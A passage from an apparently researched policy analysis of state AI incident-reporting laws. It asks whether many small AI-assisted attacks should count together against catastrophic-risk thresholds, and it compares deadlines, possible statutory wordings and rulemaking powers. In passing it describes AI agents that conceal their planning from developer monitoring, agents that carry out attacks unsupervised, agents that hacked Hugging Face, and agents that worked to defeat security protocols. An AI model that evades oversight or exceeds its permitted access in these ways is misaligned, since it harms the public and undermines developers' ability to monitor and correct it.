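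The causal wording also differs, since the theft must "result in" the injury and the loss of control must be "causing" it, whereas catastrophic risk requires only a material contribution. A developer could argue that a bomber who already knew how to build the device would have hurt the same people without the stolen model.

If an agent hid its planning from the developer's monitoring, the developer might have to report this deception before the first attack. However, this duty applies only if the deception increases catastrophic risk, which is again defined by harm from a single incident. An agent that concealed plans for 40 small attacks might not increase the risk of a large one by much.

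A loss of control that injures nobody, such as the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, generally does not have to be reported. Pho reported that Wiener thought Newsom should have chosen the original, broader draft. SB 53's whistleblower rules are broader in one respect, because their definition of a weights breach also covers property damage.

### Must the harm itself exceed the threshold?

The remaining category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", for which the statutes set no minimum. Suppose a model gives an attacker expert help with a nerve agent. The attacker releases the agent in a crowded station, but it disperses badly and seriously injures only 12 people. There was a real risk of more than 50 casualties, and the dispute would be about whether that risk materialized.

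On one reading, a risk materializes only when the feared outcome happens. The definition sets that outcome at more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so 12 injuries are not enough. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control support this reading because they expressly require only death or bodily injury, and the drafters could have used the same words here.

The other answer relies on the word "harm", which has no numerical threshold. A bank that risked losing $1 billion and lost $100 million might well say that the risk had materialized. According to SB 53's findings, reporting should also inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a failed nerve-agent attack is surely such a risk. The act requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. The New York State Senate's text has no such requirement, so this argument is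 stronger in California.

The broader reading needs a limit, because otherwise any minor injury from a dangerous capability would be reportable. A sensible limit would be to include only events that could each have caused more than 50 casualties. If an unsupervised agent flew an armed drone into a dense crowd and wounded four people, that would count as a near miss, but an attack by the same agent on four people in a house would not. Even under this reading, separate attacks would not be added together.

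The narrower reading seems slightly better because the threshold is part of the definition of the risk. Large developers still have good reason to report near misses, since they can be penalized for failing to report but not for reporting unnecessarily.

### Deadlines and known reports

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Learns enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
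| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| State's first yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In Illinois, the developer must report to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster's account of the signed act. The 24-hour disclosure goes to the police or another suitable authority.

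These deadlines are poorly suited to a long campaign. If a court treated the attacks in variant (c) as one incident and required the harm to exceed the threshold, the duty would begin with the 13th attack, when casualties reach 52. If the attacks were spread evenly over the year, the 13th would come almost four months after the first. If the developer learned of the 13th attack immediately, New York's deadline would expire before the 14th attack and California's after it.

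The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not create a general duty to warn the police about dangerous users. A rule like this would not have required OpenAI to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge suspect, because a user's questions about gun violence do not fit any of the four categories of critical safety incident.

California already accepts confidential reports from developers and members of the public through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states, so nobody outside government knows how many California has received. The first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. No penalty case under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026, and the other two laws are not yet in force. EconoTimes reported that New York's new office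 has opened registration for large developers.

A police officer or researcher who noticed the same model in several small attacks could report it through the public channel. The agencies must review reports from developers, but they "may" review the others.

### Other ways to address small attacks

Victims can sue, as one family has done over Tumbler Ridge, and police can investigate what an attacker asked a chatbot. Neither route usually measures aggregate harm, because a lawsuit is about the plaintiff's injury and an investigation is about a particular crime. The evidence on 40 attacks could therefore be spread over 40 files in different places.

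A developer's own promises may matter more. Suppose its published framework commits it to monitoring for people planning ordinary bombings, which the laws do not require. If it stopped, the attorney general could argue that it had failed "to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The developer could reply that a framework is, by definition, a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the extra promise was never legally part of it. The attorney general's argument seems better if the framework includes the promise without saying that it is legally separate. The risk of such a claim gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

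### Should the laws count total harm?

The trade coalition that opposed SB 53's July 2025 draft objected to counting a "scheme, or course of conduct", but nobody seems to have published a detailed case for or against using a yearly total of harm. Most of the arguments below are therefore inferences from how the laws and the technology work.

The simplest argument for counting total harm is that 160 casualties are just as bad for the victims whether they happen in one attack or 40. This is largely true, but some of the harm depends on timing. A hospital that could treat four wounded people every nine days might be unable to treat 160 in an hour, and some of them might die as a result.

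A better argument is that one model can help many attackers at once. A human bomb-maker can train only a few people, but a model can answer 40 in the same hour. The developer may also be able to stop all 40 from getting help by changing one safeguard, while the police have to find each attacker separately.

This advantage is smaller for an open-weight model, because people can keep using old copies. Attackers can also switch models. If they divided the 40 attacks equally among four models, each model would have helped with ten attacks that caused 40 casualties in total, and none would pass the threshold of 50. Counting casualties separately for each model would miss much of the danger people worry about.

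The main objection to counting total harm is that any widely used technology would eventually exceed the threshold. Suppose 600 million people use a model and, in one year, one in ten million of them seriously injures somebody with its help. That makes 60 casualties, which would put the model over the threshold. A model with one million users that contributed to 40 casualties would be 400 times as dangerous per user but would stay below it.

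A supporter of counting aggregate harm could answer that the model must still contribute materially and engage in listed conduct, which excludes most ordinary uses, and that exceeding the threshold would lead to assessment and disclosure, not a ban. These replies only partly solve the problem. If every popular model posed a "catastrophic risk" by law, the public could no longer use the term to identify unusually dangerous models.

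Developers also cannot detect most attacks that involve their models. A chat log may show that somebody asked about explosives but not whether they later hurt anyone, and the developer of an open-weight model may have no log. Even if the developer reads about a bombing in the news, it may not know that the bomber used its model.

However, in New York and Illinois, the reporting period does not start until the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. If a rule for reporting aggregate harm worked the same way, a developer would not break it by missing attacks it had no way of discovering. For planning, the developer could estimate aggregate harm by testing how much its model helps people carry out attacks, without tracing any particular one.

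States could also do some of the counting. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. States could then connect attacks across state lines, but only if someone had reported them.

The final objection to adding related attacks together is that these laws are about extreme events. The California State Assembly's statement that incident reporting is meant to track "severe or high-risk events" is weak evidence for this objection. The Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft used the same phrase when the threshold was 100 deaths, and the July 2025 draft with that threshold counted schemes as well as single incidents.

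A stronger reason to treat extreme events separately is that a very large attack can do all its damage before anyone learns from it, whereas after a few small attacks the police can warn the public and the developer can fix its safeguards. This supports planning for large attacks first, but it doesn't justify leaving small ones unreported, because people can learn from them only if someone notices the pattern. The case for counting total harm is therefore stronger for reporting than for the definition of catastrophic risk.

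### Four possible wordings

A legislature could word a law in different ways to count several attacks together. The table shows how many casualties each wording would count in the running example. The count in the last row is based on the assumption that 30 of the 40 attacks would have happened without the model.

| Wording | (a) Unconnected attackers | (b) One group, over a year | (c) One unsupervised agent | (d) One group, within an hour |
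|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scheme, or course of conduct" | Probably 4 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| "Series of related incidents" | 4 to 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Twelve-month total | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Twelve-month total of added harm only | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Under any of these wordings, only variant (c) would involve listed conduct.

The phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which California removed from SB 53 in 2025, works well when the attacks share a planner, but it is less clear whose conduct has to form the course. An attorney general might argue that a model's similar advice to 40 strangers is one course of conduct, so that even variant (a) counts. A legislature could prevent this dispute by specifying whether it means the attackers' conduct or the model's.

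Whether attacks form a "series of related incidents" depends on what "related" means. If attacks are related only when they share a planner, the unconnected attackers in variant (a) still account for four casualties each. If a shared method is enough, and 15 of the 40 attackers use the same method from the model, their attacks would form a series with 60 casualties. Grouping attacks by method could be a good way to find a specific failure that the developer can fix, but someone would have to compare the methods first.

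A twelve-month total is the only one of these wordings that reliably covers variant (a), because it requires no link between the attackers. But its boundaries are arbitrary. If 12 attacks occur in November and December and 12 more in January and February, counting by calendar year gives 48 casualties in each year, while a rolling twelve-month period gives 96. If the same 40 attacks were spread evenly over four years, each year would have only 40 casualties.

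Counting only added harm would best answer the objection about popular technologies, because it would exclude attacks that would have happened anyway. It is also the hardest measure to apply, because someone has to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the model. A developer could use it when testing a model before release, but it would be a poor trigger for a 72-hour report because nobody could make that estimate so quickly.

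For planned campaigns, a "series of related incidents" with a clear definition of "related" looks like the most practical choice. No wording handles variant (a) very well, because a rule broad enough to combine attacks by strangers also tends to include the background harm from any popular model.

A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the definition of "catastrophic risk" unchanged and adding a new kind of critical safety incident. For example, it could require developers to report any attack that killed or seriously injured someone if they learned that their model had contributed materially to it. The state could then look for patterns itself. Developers would file more reports, some about attacks in which the model made little difference, but they would not have to guess whether attacks by strangers were connected.

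The European Union's AI Act already takes a broadly similar approach by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including any that leads directly or indirectly to one person's death or serious harm to one person's health. Each of forty attacks could then be reportable without adding up the harm from all of them, although it is debatable whether a user's deliberate misuse of a model is an "incident" under the act.

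### Who could change or clarify the rule

Only a legislature can replace "single incident" with different words, but state agencies have some influence over what the phrase means in practice.

New York's office has the most power. The New York State Senate's text lets the office make rules to implement the act, so it could probably count coordinated strikes within an hour as a single incident. It could not count a year's unrelated attacks as one, because a rule cannot contradict the statute. The act also lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require reports of small attacks without changing the definition. From 2028, it must also publish a yearly report with any amendments it recommends.

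California's agencies have less room to act than New York's. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a note by Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts New York's broad rulemaking power with SB 53, which gives the supervising agency no such power. The Department of Technology could presumably comment on "catastrophic risk" in its yearly review of three other definitions, though nothing requires it to. The earlier draft let the attorney general update a definition by rule, but that definition was "large developer", according to the California State Assembly.

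In Illinois, the emergency management agency must recommend any updates to the act in yearly reports that begin by January 2029, but the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text gives the agency no general power to make rules under the act. The attorney general in each of the three states also has some practical influence, because suing over an unreported series of attacks would give a court the chance to interpret the phrase.

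Congress could also affect the result. Each state can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal rule that counted related attacks could therefore replace the states' reporting rules for developers that chose it. Congress might instead preempt the state laws altogether, as President Trump's policy framework urges, according to DWT.

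California is the state most likely to change its law soon. In August 2026, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Ziosi and colleagues argued in a Carnegie report that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Governor Newsom had already commissioned a review in September. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and to agents that worked to defeat security protocols.

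The review's 18 November recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announced proposals do not specify how to count separate attacks. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

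Wider reporting could bring small attacks under the law even if the definition of catastrophic risk stays the same. A shutdown power would make the choice of counting rule more important. If a popular model exceeds a yearly threshold because a tiny share of its users are violent, an extra report would be a small burden, but a shutdown would cut off hundreds of millions of people who had done nothing wrong. A legislature could reasonably set a low threshold for reports and a much higher one for shutdowns.
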